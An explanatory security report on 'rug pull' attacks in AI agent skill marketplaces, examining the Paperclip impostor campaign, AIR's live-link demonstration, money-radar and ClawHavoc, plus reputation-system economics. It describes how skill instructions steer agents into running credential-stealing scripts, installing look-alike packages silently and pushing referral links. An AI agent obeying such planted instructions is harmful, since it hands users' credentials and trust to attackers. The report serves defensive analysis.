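# Rug-pull attacks in AI skill marketplaces: how a trusted publisher can ship a malicious update, and what limits the damage

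## Skills, marketplaces and the delayed malicious update

AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks for a user by reading and writing files, running code and calling online services. Many agents can take on new kinds of work by loading skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that other people have written and shared. In a rug pull attack, a publisher offers a harmless skill, waits until people have installed it, and then replaces its content with something malicious. Users who approved the original version receive the new one without being asked to approve it.

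Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 and released the specification as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, and that community marketplaces grew to hundreds of thousands of packages over the same period. Users have a practical reason to install skills made by other people. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

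### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill's only required file is SKILL.md, a text file with a header and a body. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the header to include a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The body contains the instructions in prose, with no restrictions on format. A skill may also include scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. The format does not require a version number. An author can enter one in an optional metadata field, but the field accepts any text, so a skill's content can change while its stated version stays the same.

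Jiang and colleagues define a skill more formally as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that turns what the agent observes into actions, T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface through which an agent or another program calls the skill. A skill can combine many tools, each of which is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search. Since π can be prose, code or both, a publisher can change what an agent does as easily by editing a sentence as by editing a program.

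Agents load skills in three stages to save room in the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). At start-up, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) each, into its system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for the session. When the user makes a request, the model compares it with those descriptions and loads the full SKILL.md of any skill that seems relevant. Last, the agent opens reference files or runs scripts, but only if the task requires them. Li and colleagues point out that when the agent runs a script, the script's output enters the context window but its source code never does.

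When a publisher edits a skill's description, the new text influences the agent from its next start, even if the user never calls on the skill. The publisher can also edit a script, which runs where the model cannot inspect it.

### Whose permissions a skill uses

According to Li and colleagues, skill instructions enter the context with the authority of system-prompt content, and nothing marks them as untrusted. The Hacker News (2026) describes their authority as slightly lower, roughly that of a user prompt. Neither description will hold everywhere, because how a model resolves a conflict between a skill and its user varies by model and host program. In both descriptions, though, the agent treats the text as instructions to follow.

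The agent then follows the skill's instructions with its own access. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* warns that plugins, packages that can bundle skills with other extensions, can execute arbitrary code with the user's privileges. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes a lack of isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority, which lets a malicious skill act through sessions where the agent is already logged in. Exposure depends on the host. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code now offers isolation modes that users can switch on. The specification also lets skill authors list the tools a skill may use, but support for this field is experimental and some hosts ignore it.

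Li and colleagues express the resulting problem in set notation, where A is every action open to the agent and D is the smaller set of actions that a skill declares. A user who installs a PDF converter expects only the actions in D, such as reading one file and writing another. Installation grants all of A, so the skill can also take actions outside D in every later session. The approval still applies if the skill's content changes, because it is attached to the skill's identity rather than to the text the user saw.

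### Marketplaces and the signals they show

A skill marketplace is a public site or registry that lists and ranks skills for installation. ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent, and skills.sh, which the web company Vercel runs, are two of the best known. A skill's publisher is the account that controls its content, which may belong to a person, a company or another AI agent. Li and colleagues found no marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity.

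In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, the security firm Trail of Bits distinguishes public skill marketplaces from distribution channels with procedural controls. It thinks an organisation that decides which sources to accept and who may approve a skill can plausibly keep malicious skills out. Public marketplaces offer one-click installation of skills from almost anyone, and Trail of Bits strongly discourages using them for agents in sensitive settings. It recommends that organisations curate their own collections instead.

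Someone browsing a public marketplace has to rely on reputation signals, meaning anything that people take as evidence of trustworthiness. Install counts are the most prominent, but they measure uptake, not how carefully a skill was checked. On the skills.sh page for *trailofbits/skills-curated*, a collection that the security firm Trail of Bits vetted, the most popular skill has only 92 installs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* also notes that Vercel reports installs, not separate users.

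Other signals include a place on a trending list, user ratings, GitHub stars, the age of the publisher's account, its record of earlier versions, and a clean result from a security scanner. Some skills are also labelled "verified" or "official". Anyone can claim those labels, according to ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, and whether anyone enforces them depends on the marketplace.

An agent choosing among installed skills has less to go on than a person does. It matches the request against names and descriptions written by the publisher. Li and colleagues say that automated tools share the human preference for highly ranked skills when installing them. Names, descriptions and rankings don't guarantee what a skill will contain next month. A scanner examines the content more directly, but only in the version it scans.

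### Three ways the content changes after approval

In the simplest case, the user fetches a new version. Under Anthropic's instructions for people who run their own plugin marketplace, the publisher pushes changes to a code repository and users refresh their local copy with an update command. Users choose when to run the command, but it requests whatever version is newest, and reviewing the content is optional.

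Automatic updating removes even that step. Claude Code can refresh a marketplace at start-up, update every plugin installed from it to the latest version, and then prompt the user to reload. As of April 2026, this was on by default for Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for third-party ones, according to the company's documentation. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (26 August 2026) announced that GitHub Copilot administrators can opt individual marketplaces into automatic updates for their staff, provided the marketplace is on the organisation's permitted list. That list restricts the source of plugins but not each new version that comes from it. Anthropic's community marketplace, by contrast, has a catalogue that pins each plugin to one exact version.

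The third route is a live reference, a link inside a skill to outside content that can change without a new version of the skill. The installed files stay the same, so comparing them with the approved version would show no difference. The link may lead to a web page whose text the agent reads as further instructions, a script that it downloads and runs, or a software package with no specified version, in which case the agent installs whichever version is current. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) puts outside links and dependencies that can control an agent at runtime in a separate risk category, rated medium.

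In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested this route with a harmless payload that only collected the user's email address. AIR promoted a fake skill through a marketplace and an Instagram advertisement, and every scanner it tried marked the skill safe. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* doubts AIR's claim to have reached about 26,000 agents but accepts that the method works, because the scanners checked only the submitted package, and the page it linked to could still be changed afterwards.

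PromptArmor, a security vendor, analysed 1,046,413 skills and found that 522,456, about half, contained an external URL. That is an upper limit on how many could be exposed to a malicious change in a linked page, because it includes skills that only send data to an outside service. Li and colleagues cite a narrower count by AIR, which found that 17,822 of 142,836 skills, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Both figures come from companies that sell protection, and neither measures how many of the linked pages have ever turned malicious.

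### The rug pull, step by step

The term "rug pull" comes from cryptocurrency fraud, in which the promoters of a new token attract investors' money, withdraw it and disappear. Security researchers applied it to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside tool servers. An MCP server registers its tools with the agent's software when the two connect, and the server's operator can change the tools or their descriptions after a user has checked them. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists "Rug Pull / Dynamic Behavior Change" among 38 threats to the protocol and links it to the lack of any mandatory check on a server's identity or the integrity of its content.

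Li and colleagues classify the same attack on skills as "post-installation modification". They consider it worse than the MCP version because no mechanism notifies the user that installed content has changed. That is not true of every host, since Claude Code notifies users that an update has arrived, but the notice is not a request for approval.

Applied to skills, then, a rug pull is a malicious change to something that people already trust, made by whoever controls it. It runs in four steps:

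1. The publisher releases something harmless. The skill does what its description promises, so a reviewer who reads every line finds nothing wrong, because nothing is wrong yet.
2. The skill gathers installs. Its count rises, it may reach a trending list, and the publisher acquires a clean history. A publisher in a hurry can inflate the numbers with automated accounts.
3. The publisher changes the content, through a new version or through a live reference. In the July 2026 campaign around the AI tool Paperclip, which Zenity Labs uncovered, six days separated the first clean listing from the malicious instructions.
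4. The publisher harvests. The changed skill collects whatever the agent can reach, such as passwords, cloud credentials or private code, from the installed base, meaning all the machines and agents that already have the skill and may receive its next version.

The delay makes the attack worthwhile. A skill that openly carries a malicious payload has to get past the scrutiny of every new user. In a rug pull, users scrutinize the skill while it is still harmless, and the publisher can use the install count to decide when to release the malicious update.

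### Attacks that resemble it

Three other software supply chain attacks look much the same in news reports, but they differ in who controls the skill and whether a harmless period came first.

| Attack | Who makes the malicious content | Harmless period first? | Reaches existing users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug pull | The publisher who earned the trust | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious from its first day | The original publisher | No | No, each victim must install it |
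| Hijacked account | An intruder | Yes, and genuine | Yes |
| Sold or handed-over project | A new owner | Yes, and usually genuine | Yes |

ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub in early 2026, is the standard example of skills that were malicious from the start. Li and colleagues put the number of malicious skills at 1,184 or more. Many used typosquatting, meaning their names closely resembled those of popular skills. Better checks at publication could in principle catch such skills, since the harmful material is already present. In a rug pull, the first version is harmless, so the same checks would correctly pass it.

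In a hijacking, an intruder steals the publisher's credentials, takes over the account or claims an abandoned name, and then releases a malicious version through the usual channel. The publisher is also a victim and has good reason to report the attack and recover the account. Stronger login protection would prevent many hijackings, but it wouldn't stop a publisher who planned the malicious update from the beginning.

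Control of a skill can pass to someone else through a sale or handover, without a break-in. The owner may sell the repository or account, or give it away because they are tired of maintaining it, and the new owner may want it mainly for its users. The listing can keep its name and install count. The skill format doesn't require an owner field, so an agent that loads the skill has no standard way to detect the change of control.

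Usage is looser than the table suggests. In Li and colleagues' taxonomy, post-installation modification covers both an author who turns malicious and an attacker who has taken over the author's channel. This grouping makes some sense, because hijacked and sold projects share the central feature of a rug pull, which is that the new content inherits the trust users placed in the old. Users approved a named skill based on what it contained and who was behind it at the time. Either can change while the name stays the same, and the next version arrives on their machines with the original permission still in force.

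## Cases where the trust came first and the malicious content later

The fullest record of a rug pull on a skill marketplace comes from skills.sh, where in July 2026 someone listed harmless copies of real skills and changed them six days later. Zenity Labs found the campaign, recovered its files and reported it to the platforms. AIR's demonstration a month earlier followed a similar sequence with real users. In both cases, the publisher changed the clean content only after people had installed the skill, and much of the trust in it came from someone else's name.

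### The Paperclip campaign

Paperclip is a popular AI tool whose public code repository includes a set of skills for planning work and managing agents. The repository belongs to the GitHub organisation paperclipai. On 2 July 2026, a new GitHub account created an organisation called getpaperclipai and copied all of Paperclip's code into it. The account's operator, whom Zenity calls Karli, also registered a look-alike web domain that day.

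The copied skills first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. Their files were still identical to the originals, so a reviewer who compared the two sets could have objected only to the publisher's name. One skill already showed 2,264 installs.

On 6 July, Karli added code to three routine functions of the Paperclip server, which was in the same repository as the skills, and left the skill documents unchanged. When someone running the copied software used one of these functions, the server fetched a program from a machine that Karli controlled, ran it and deleted it. People who had installed only the skills were not yet at risk. A reviewer who checked only the skills would still have passed them, but one who read the whole repository might have found the new code.

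Karli made the skills themselves malicious on 11 July by adding instructions that sent agents to an installation guide, and put identical copies of the guide in seven places in the repository. The guide described the look-alike repository as the only supported source of Paperclip and steered agents away from the genuine package. One set-up step was to download and run a program from Karli's server, so Karli could replace the program at any time without editing the skills again.

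That program checked 127 locations on a Mac or Unix machine, and 108 on Windows, for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the configuration files of AI coding tools. It sent whatever it found to Karli. Zenity concludes from these locations that Karli was targeting developers' computers, automated build machines and agent workspaces.

Karli also exploited the way agents load skills in stages. The main skill files described legitimate tasks, and an agent opened the installation guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some of the skills didn't mention the guide but referred the agent to the central Paperclip skill, which referred it to the guide. Anyone who checked one of these skills by itself would have seen ordinary instructions and a pointer to another skill from the same publisher.

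On the day of the change, the family reached number eight on the skills.sh 24-hour trending list. It appeared there again later in July.

Karli meanwhile tried to spread the same kind of credential stealer through the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python code, with much less success. On 13 July, Karli published a package that impersonated Browser Use, another popular AI tool, along with a skill with instructions for agents to install the package. Amazon's automated scanner and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the package in under two hours. On 20 July, a second package appeared with harmless public source code, but the version users downloaded contained the stealer. Mańkowski reported it within the hour. PyPI still recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, despite the quick reports.

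The malicious skills went unreported for three weeks. Zenity's evidence doesn't show why, but one possible reason is that the skills contained written directions for fetching the stealer, in a secondary document, whereas the PyPI packages contained the stealer itself. The packages also already contained it when PyPI first recorded them, so they had no harmless period to build a following.

On 30 July, Karli also added a step that automatically fetched and ran the remote program when someone installed the copied Paperclip software. Until then, the attack had depended on an agent following the guide or someone using one of the altered server functions.

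Zenity found the skills late on 1 August while preparing a talk for the Black Hat security conference. It was running a large batch of skills in a test environment to watch what they did, a method it calls detonation. It saw the Paperclip family collect credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. By then the family's install counters totaled more than 1.7 million. Copies of the instructions may still exist elsewhere.

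### What the Paperclip figures can support

The 1.7 million figure is the sum of the install counters for several skills, and Zenity does not know how many people the campaign affected.

The install counts appear to include a lot of double counting. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, an average of just under 7,800 each. Later, several of the skills each showed nearly 300,000. The counts would be this even if most installs included all six skills, adding six to the total each time. On that assumption, the 1.7 million displayed installs would correspond to about 280,000 installations of the set. That figure could still count the same person or build machine many times.

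An installation could lead to a theft only if an agent opened the guide and followed it, or the user ran the copied software. If someone already had the genuine Paperclip running, their agent might never have had a reason to read the installation instructions. Zenity therefore advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and otherwise treating the installation as an exposure that needs checking.

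Zenity does not give the share of installs that happened while the skills were clean. The closest figure is the 46,600 installs from 11 July, but it comes from a page that ranked skills over 24 hours, so it may be a daily count rather than a running total. The page also dates from the same day as the malicious change, so some of those installs may have come after the change.

If 46,600 was the running total, it was less than 3% of the final count, and nearly all the displayed installs came after the skills had turned malicious. The harmless period would then have mattered mainly because it helped the skills reach the trending list, where new users found them. If 46,600 was a daily count, there could have been more earlier users. This matters for defence because keeping an old version would have protected someone who installed on 8 July, but not someone who first installed on 20 July and had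 no clean version to keep.

The early count of 2,264 is even harder to interpret. Karli had created the repository only three days before, and the record doesn't show how one of its skills had gained so many installs. Users may have mistaken it for the real project, automated systems may have installed it, or Karli may have inflated the number. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* describes a demonstration in which the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly artificially raised the popularity of his own backdoored skill for OpenClaw, which led many users to download it. Inflation is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that Karli did it. If the early installs were fake, the clean skills had earned less trust than their install counts suggested.

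Press accounts make the delay sound more deliberate than the evidence can show. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* calls patience the trick behind the attack, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who added malicious code once the downloads had built up. Both articles rely on findings from Zenity, which sells security products for agents, so neither independently confirms them. Zenity's own claim about the delay is only that the listings could begin gathering installs and reputation before their content became malicious.

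The dates are consistent with a planned wait, since Karli had malicious code in the repository by 6 July and left the skills untouched for another five days. They are also consistent with an attacker who tried the server code first and turned to the skills when it needed wider distribution. In either case, the skills were clean for only six days. A rule that delayed new skills for a week after their first listing would have outlasted that period, but the change on 11 July would still have gone unnoticed unless someone inspected the new content.

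The copied name also limits what the case proves. Zenity describes a copy of Paperclip, not a break-in at the original project, although TechRadar compares the campaign to attacks that compromise a trusted package. Karli had no record of honest publishing when the skills appeared. Users who recognised the name were relying on the reputation of the real Paperclip developers, and checking who owned the listing could have exposed the impostor on 5 July, while every skill file was still harmless. The campaign therefore combines a rug pull with typosquatting. It shows that a marketplace listing can keep its identity and install count while its content turns malicious, but it is weak evidence about publishers who have earned a good reputation over years.

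According to The Next Web, Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, which it believes were meant for later attacks. Their purpose is a guess until somebody uses them. An empty package name can age without containing anything for a reviewer to examine.

### AIR's demonstration

AIR made the change without editing its skill. Two of its researchers, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, said in an account published on 22 June 2026 that they had prepared the experiment in less than an hour. Their skill, brand-landingpage, was aimed at people without technical training. It offered to interview users about their brand and build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool.

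AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository on GitHub to gain credibility. The Hacker News reports that the repository had about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, and that its maintainers accepted the submission after a few days. GitHub counts stars for a whole repository, so AIR's new skill appeared under the same star count as skills that had been there much longer. AIR then targeted its Instagram advertisement at marketers, salespeople and designers.

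In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no malicious code in the skill file. In the file's first phase, the agent was to consult the documentation for Stitch's software kit, treat it as authoritative, and install the kit if it was missing. The agent was to handle the details without bothering the user. Two links at the end of the file led to the documentation, on a domain that had Stitch in its name but belonged to AIR.

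Hoppe points out that each of these instructions would be reasonable in an honest skill for new software. Tools change quickly, so an agent should prefer current documentation to its own memory, and people without technical training don't want to deal with installation. Only the address was wrong. A reviewer could have looked up the official site and compared the two, but would have had to question a link that worked and showed the right material. Hoppe's view that anyone who didn't already know where Google hosts Stitch had no chance of noticing therefore seems too strong.

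At first, the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script that carried the harmless payload.

The evidence for the different parts of this account varies in strength:

- **Confirmed by an outsider:** Hoppe found the skill file in the marketplace repository, with its instructions and the links to AIR's domain, and traced the submission and its review on GitHub. The file was still available on 23 September 2026, three months after AIR had disclosed what it was for.
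- **Supported by separate work:** The Hacker News notes that other researchers had independently demonstrated the scanners' blind spot for outside links.
- **On AIR's word alone:** AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, that some of them ran on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one.

AIR has a commercial interest in the last group of claims, because it was launching a managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the same write-up. However, its counting method suited the question better than an install counter. AIR counted agents by the email addresses that its script sent back, so each reply meant that an agent had read the changed page and followed the new instructions. Nobody outside AIR has checked the resulting figure, but if accurate, it measures how many agents acted on the change, which the 1.7 million displayed installs in the Paperclip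 case do not.

The available accounts give no date for the skill's acceptance or for the change to the page, so how long the link remained harmless is unknown. Much as in the Paperclip case, AIR had not spent years earning the trust of skill users. It appeared trustworthy because of a popular repository and Google's product name, and its domain was an imitation from the start. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of how a live reference works than of how a publisher's own reputation can mislead users.

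### A skill that its publisher could redirect

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found a real-world skill on ClawHub, money-radar, that gave its publisher this kind of continuing control. It was presented as an adviser on brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, it had the agent fetch a product list from a website the publisher controlled. The list held about 60 products in eight categories, with referral links that the skill instructed the agent to always use.

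The publisher could edit the list to change what every installed copy recommended. Users would see these recommendations as advice from their own agent. Unit 42 describes this as a way to earn commissions, for example by moving users towards products that paid more. It had also seen the website's domain in earlier malicious campaigns.

Money-radar does not fit the strict definition of a rug pull well, because the referral scheme was part of the skill from the beginning and Unit 42 does not report a harmless period. It is still relevant because its publisher built remote control into the skill and had a reason to use it. It also shows that a change behind a live reference can work against the user just by altering the advice, without stealing a password or running a program. OpenClaw banned the account and deleted the skill after Unit 42 reported it.

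Unit 42 also uses the term "rug pull" for another ClawHub skill, letssendit, but in the older financial sense. The skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before a new token launched, so that the operator could buy first at the lowest price and later sell to outside buyers, who would have been the victims. The scheme did not depend on changing a skill that users already trusted.

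### ClawHavoc as a contrast

The skills in ClawHavoc, the ClawHub campaign of early 2026, were malicious from the day they were published. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, of which it attributed 335 to this campaign. They posed as tools such as wallet trackers, trading bots and video tools, and told users to install malware presented as a prerequisite. By 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that ClawHub required publishers only to have a GitHub account at least a week old. The attackers relied on volume and familiar names, and anyone who inspected a listing on its first day could have seen the false prerequisite. However, Unit 42 found that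 some of the early malicious skills on ClawHub sent Mac users through text-sharing sites, where the attackers could update the harmful content without editing the published skill.

Outside researchers uncovered the Paperclip, money-radar and ClawHavoc skills by examining their content or watching them run, not through a falling rating or a damaged publisher record.

| Case | Clean period | Who held control | What changed | How it came to light | How long it ran |
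|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip, July 2026 | Six days for the skill documents, from 5 to 11 July | The account that created the look-alike project | The skills began sending agents to a malicious installation guide | Zenity Labs ran the skills in a test environment | 22 days from the malicious change to removal on 2 August |
| AIR demonstration, June 2026 | Unknown; the link was harmless when the marketplace accepted the skill | AIR controlled the linked page; the marketplace's maintainers accepted the skill | The page behind the link, while the skill's files stayed the same | AIR published its own account | Unknown for the changed page; Hoppe found the skill file still available on 23 September |
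| Money-radar, found February–May 2026 | None established; the referral scheme was built in | The original publisher | The publisher could change the recommended products and links remotely | Unit 42 analysed skills on ClawHub | Start date unknown; it ended when OpenClaw deleted the skill |
| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | None | The accounts that published the skills | No later change was needed, because the first versions were malicious | Koi audited the whole marketplace | Start date unknown; related malware servers were still active more than three months after disclosure |

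## Why a clean record does not predict the next update

In a rug pull, the attacker decides when to stop publishing harmless versions, so checking a publisher's history before installing a skill doesn't show whether the next update will be safe. That history is more useful for predicting accidental faults, because a careless programmer tends to go on making mistakes at a similar rate.

Earlier work by economists and computer scientists on other markets points to two reasons why a clean record does not predict a publisher's next update. The record may not distinguish an honest publisher from a patient attacker. And a publisher who has been honest so far may eventually gain more from an attack than from staying honest.

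### What fifty clean versions show

Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a publisher is planning an attack, which is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Each time the publisher releases a clean version, the user multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(clean version if the publisher is an attacker) ÷ P(clean version if the publisher is honest)

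An attacker who behaves exactly like an honest publisher until the attack is just as likely as an honest publisher to release each of those clean versions. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so after 50 clean versions the odds that the publisher is an attacker are still 1 to 99, or a 1% chance.

Real attackers may be less patient, in which case a clean record does carry some information. If half of all would-be attackers struck within their first ten versions, fifty clean versions would rule them out and cut the chance that the publisher is an attacker to about 0.5%. Any attackers left would be the ones willing to wait for a large audience.

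A spotless record can even count slightly against a publisher. If 2% of honest versions contain a fault that users notice, an honest publisher has only a 36% chance of releasing 50 versions without one. An attacker careful enough to avoid every fault would always have a clean record, so after 50 clean versions, a user who saw a 1% chance that the publisher was such an attacker should raise it to 2.7%. These figures are illustrative, and being careful is not a reason to distrust a publisher. But the value of a clean record as evidence depends on how attackers behave before they strike, and users can't learn that from the record.

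The risk in the next update also depends on timing. It equals the probability that the publisher is an attacker multiplied by the probability that an attacker would choose that version. Someone who wants to reach 50,000 machines has little reason to attack at 500 installs. The second probability therefore rises with the install count, and a patient attacker is most likely to attack when the publisher has a long clean record and many installs.

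*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the general case, in which one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, such as giving accurate information or performing useful services. It benefits from building a good reputation this way, and under some conditions it also benefits from exploiting that reputation. A publisher who maintains a good skill for months before attacking is performing a useful service in Sobel's sense, and users benefit from it until the attack.

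Publishing clean versions doesn't distinguish honest publishers from attackers, because it isn't much more work for attackers. Both have to write and maintain a working skill, but an attacker can avoid most of that work by copying someone else's project, as the Paperclip impostor did.

### How a reputation score treats the same record

Many rating systems turn a publisher's history into a number. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed one of the best-known formulas, which they based on the beta distribution from statistics. In its simplest form, the score is

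(good + 1) ÷ (good + bad + 2)

where "good" and "bad" are counts of past outcomes. A newcomer with no history scores 0.5, and someone with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail interpret the result as the probability that the next outcome will be good.

A publisher with 50 clean versions would score 51 ÷ 52, or 0.981, under the beta model. The score rises with every clean release, even though those releases would not help a user applying Bayes' rule distinguish an honest publisher from a perfect imitator. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the beta model is static, meaning that it assumes each participant has a fixed probability of behaving well, so each good outcome is further evidence that the probability is high. This assumption suits a publisher who makes mistakes at a constant rate, but not one who plans to release 50 clean versions and then a malicious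 update.

If version 51 is malicious, the score falls only to 51 ÷ 53, or 0.9623. The attacker would still rank above an honest publisher whose 24 versions are all clean (0.9615).

Jøsang and Ismail offer a partial remedy, because they recognised that people change their behaviour. Their forgetting factor, λ, is a number between 0 and 1. Whenever a new rating arrives, the system multiplies the old totals by λ before adding it. With λ = 1 the system forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it counts only the latest rating. Applying their formula to the same publisher gives these scores:

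| Forgetting factor λ | After 50 clean versions | After one malicious version | After three more clean versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing forgotten) | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| 0.9 | 0.916 | 0.833 | 0.856 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.719 |
| 0 (latest version only) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Weighting recent behaviour more heavily makes the malicious version count for more, but it also discards most of an honest publisher's history. At λ = 0.5, 50 clean versions earn a score of 0.750, barely above the 0.733 that three would earn. The attacker also recovers faster. If all versions counted equally, the attacker would need 51 more clean versions to return to 0.981, but at λ = 0.5 three are enough to regain most of the loss.

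An attacker can exploit this recovery by alternating between good and bad conduct. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that malicious agents can always find a cycle that lets them exploit four types of trust model indefinitely. No single fixed cycle could exploit a fifth model, AER, forever. That result matters for sellers who want to keep cheating from the same account, but a publisher planning one large theft needs only the first cycle.

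Serious offences could also count more heavily, which Jøsang and Ismail's system permits. If one malicious version counted as 100 bad outcomes, the publisher's score would drop from 0.981 to 0.336, giving new users a clear warning.

Neither adjustment helps users tell the two kinds of publisher apart before version 51 comes out, because the attacker and an honest publisher with the same history have identical scores at any setting. The attacker's score falls only after somebody has received the malicious version, recognised it and reported it. Recognising it may take a long time, because a skill can copy a password and still complete the requested task. Satisfied users might even give the malicious version good ratings, which would raise the score.

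### Cheating against reputation systems in a simulation

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested how well reputation systems hold up against sellers who plan their cheating. It simulated a marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers over 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a deliberate strategy. Buyers paid in advance and discovered only after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them. The simulation favored the reputation systems because every buyer reported honestly and all buyers could see the reports.

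The strategy closest to a rug pull exploited this delay. Sellers behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15, then abandoned their accounts and opened new ones. These cheaters earned only 59% as much as honest sellers under the beta score, but the strategy worked against some of the other systems. Under one designed by Yu and Singh, the cheaters earned 270% of the honest sellers' profit.

Kerr and Cohen attribute the failure to buyers preferring sellers they already trusted over unknown accounts. This defence depends on buyers choosing a seller for each purchase. Users with automatic updates don't choose again, so they receive the malicious version even if a better-rated publisher offers a similar skill. The 59% result is good evidence that reputation can steer new customers away from returning cheaters, but it provides little evidence about users who have already installed a skill.

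Other strategies defeated the beta score:

- **Honest on small sales, dishonest on large ones:** These sellers earned 126% of the honest profit. The score gave each sale equal weight, so a run of cheap honest sales could cover for an expensive theft.
- **Cheating from the start and then returning under a new name:** This earned 229%. The cheaters also advertised goods they couldn't supply, which made it harder for buyers to find honest sellers.
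- **Offering the same goods from many accounts:** This earned 307%, without the sellers needing to cheat any individual customer, because the extra listings won them more of the sales.

A harmless typo fix and a malicious update that reaches every machine with the skill installed each count as one version, though the malicious update can do far more harm. An attacker can therefore build up a clean record with trivial releases.

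Kerr and Cohen regard their results as proof that these weaknesses exist, not as estimates of how often people exploit them. They also describe an "exit problem", which they call extremely difficult to combat but did not simulate separately. A seller who plans to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation and can cheat as much as possible without consequence.

### When an attack is worth more than honest business

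Jøsang and Ismail call reputation an asset, and its owner can use it up in one profitable fraud. They cite three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which came partly from rating one another favourably and partly from earlier honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before completing the purchase.

A simple calculation shows when a skill publisher would gain by doing the same. Let h be the monthly income the publisher earns by staying honest. Let d be the discount factor, the present value of one dollar due next month. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the business might not last. The total value of remaining honest is

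V = h + dh + d²h + … = h ÷ (1 − d)

An attack reaches N machines. If q is the chance that the malicious content runs on a given machine and v is the average value to the attacker of each machine compromised, the attack is worth q·v·N. Someone who cares only about money will therefore attack when

q·v·N > h ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose, for example, that the skill earns $500 a month and d is 0.98. Staying honest is worth $500 ÷ 0.02, or $25,000. If the content runs on one machine in twenty and each compromised machine is worth $10, q·v is $0.50. The attack is then more profitable than honesty above 50,000 machines.

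The threshold depends heavily on what the publisher has to lose. All the figures in the table are illustrative, and q·v is $0.50 throughout.

| Publisher | Monthly income h | Discount factor d | Value of honesty V | Attack pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest steady business | $500 | 0.98 | $25,000 | 50,000 machines |
| Same business, likely to close soon | $500 | 0.80 | $2,500 | 5,000 machines |
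| Free skill with a small side benefit | $5 | 0.98 | $250 | 500 machines |
| Free skill with no benefit to its publisher | $0 | 0.98 | $0 | Any number |
| Company whose wider business depends on trust | $1,000,000 | 0.98 | $50,000,000 | 100 million machines |

A free skill may earn its publisher no income. In that case, each new user increases what the publisher could gain from an attack without increasing the reward for staying honest. Many users find high install counts reassuring, but more installs also make an attack more profitable.

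The calculation leaves out restraints other than income. Most people would not steal passwords for any amount of money, and many who publish free software value the respect of other programmers or the help it gives their careers. Fear of prosecution also deters attacks, though it does little to deter someone with an untraceable account. The threshold therefore shows where income alone no longer restrains a publisher, but it does not mean that every popular free skill will turn malicious.

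An average value for v also hides large differences between machines. Most compromised laptops may be worth a few dollars to an attacker, while one machine holding a company's cloud credentials could be worth more than $25,000. An attacker targeting a particular company might need to reach only that machine.

### Why honest sellers need something to lose

The comparison between future income and a single large gain comes from the economics of product quality. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, considered markets where buyers can't judge quality before they buy. A seller in such a market can cut quality and earn extra profit until customers notice. Shapiro concluded that high-quality goods must sell for more than they cost to make, because otherwise the seller would have no future profit to protect.

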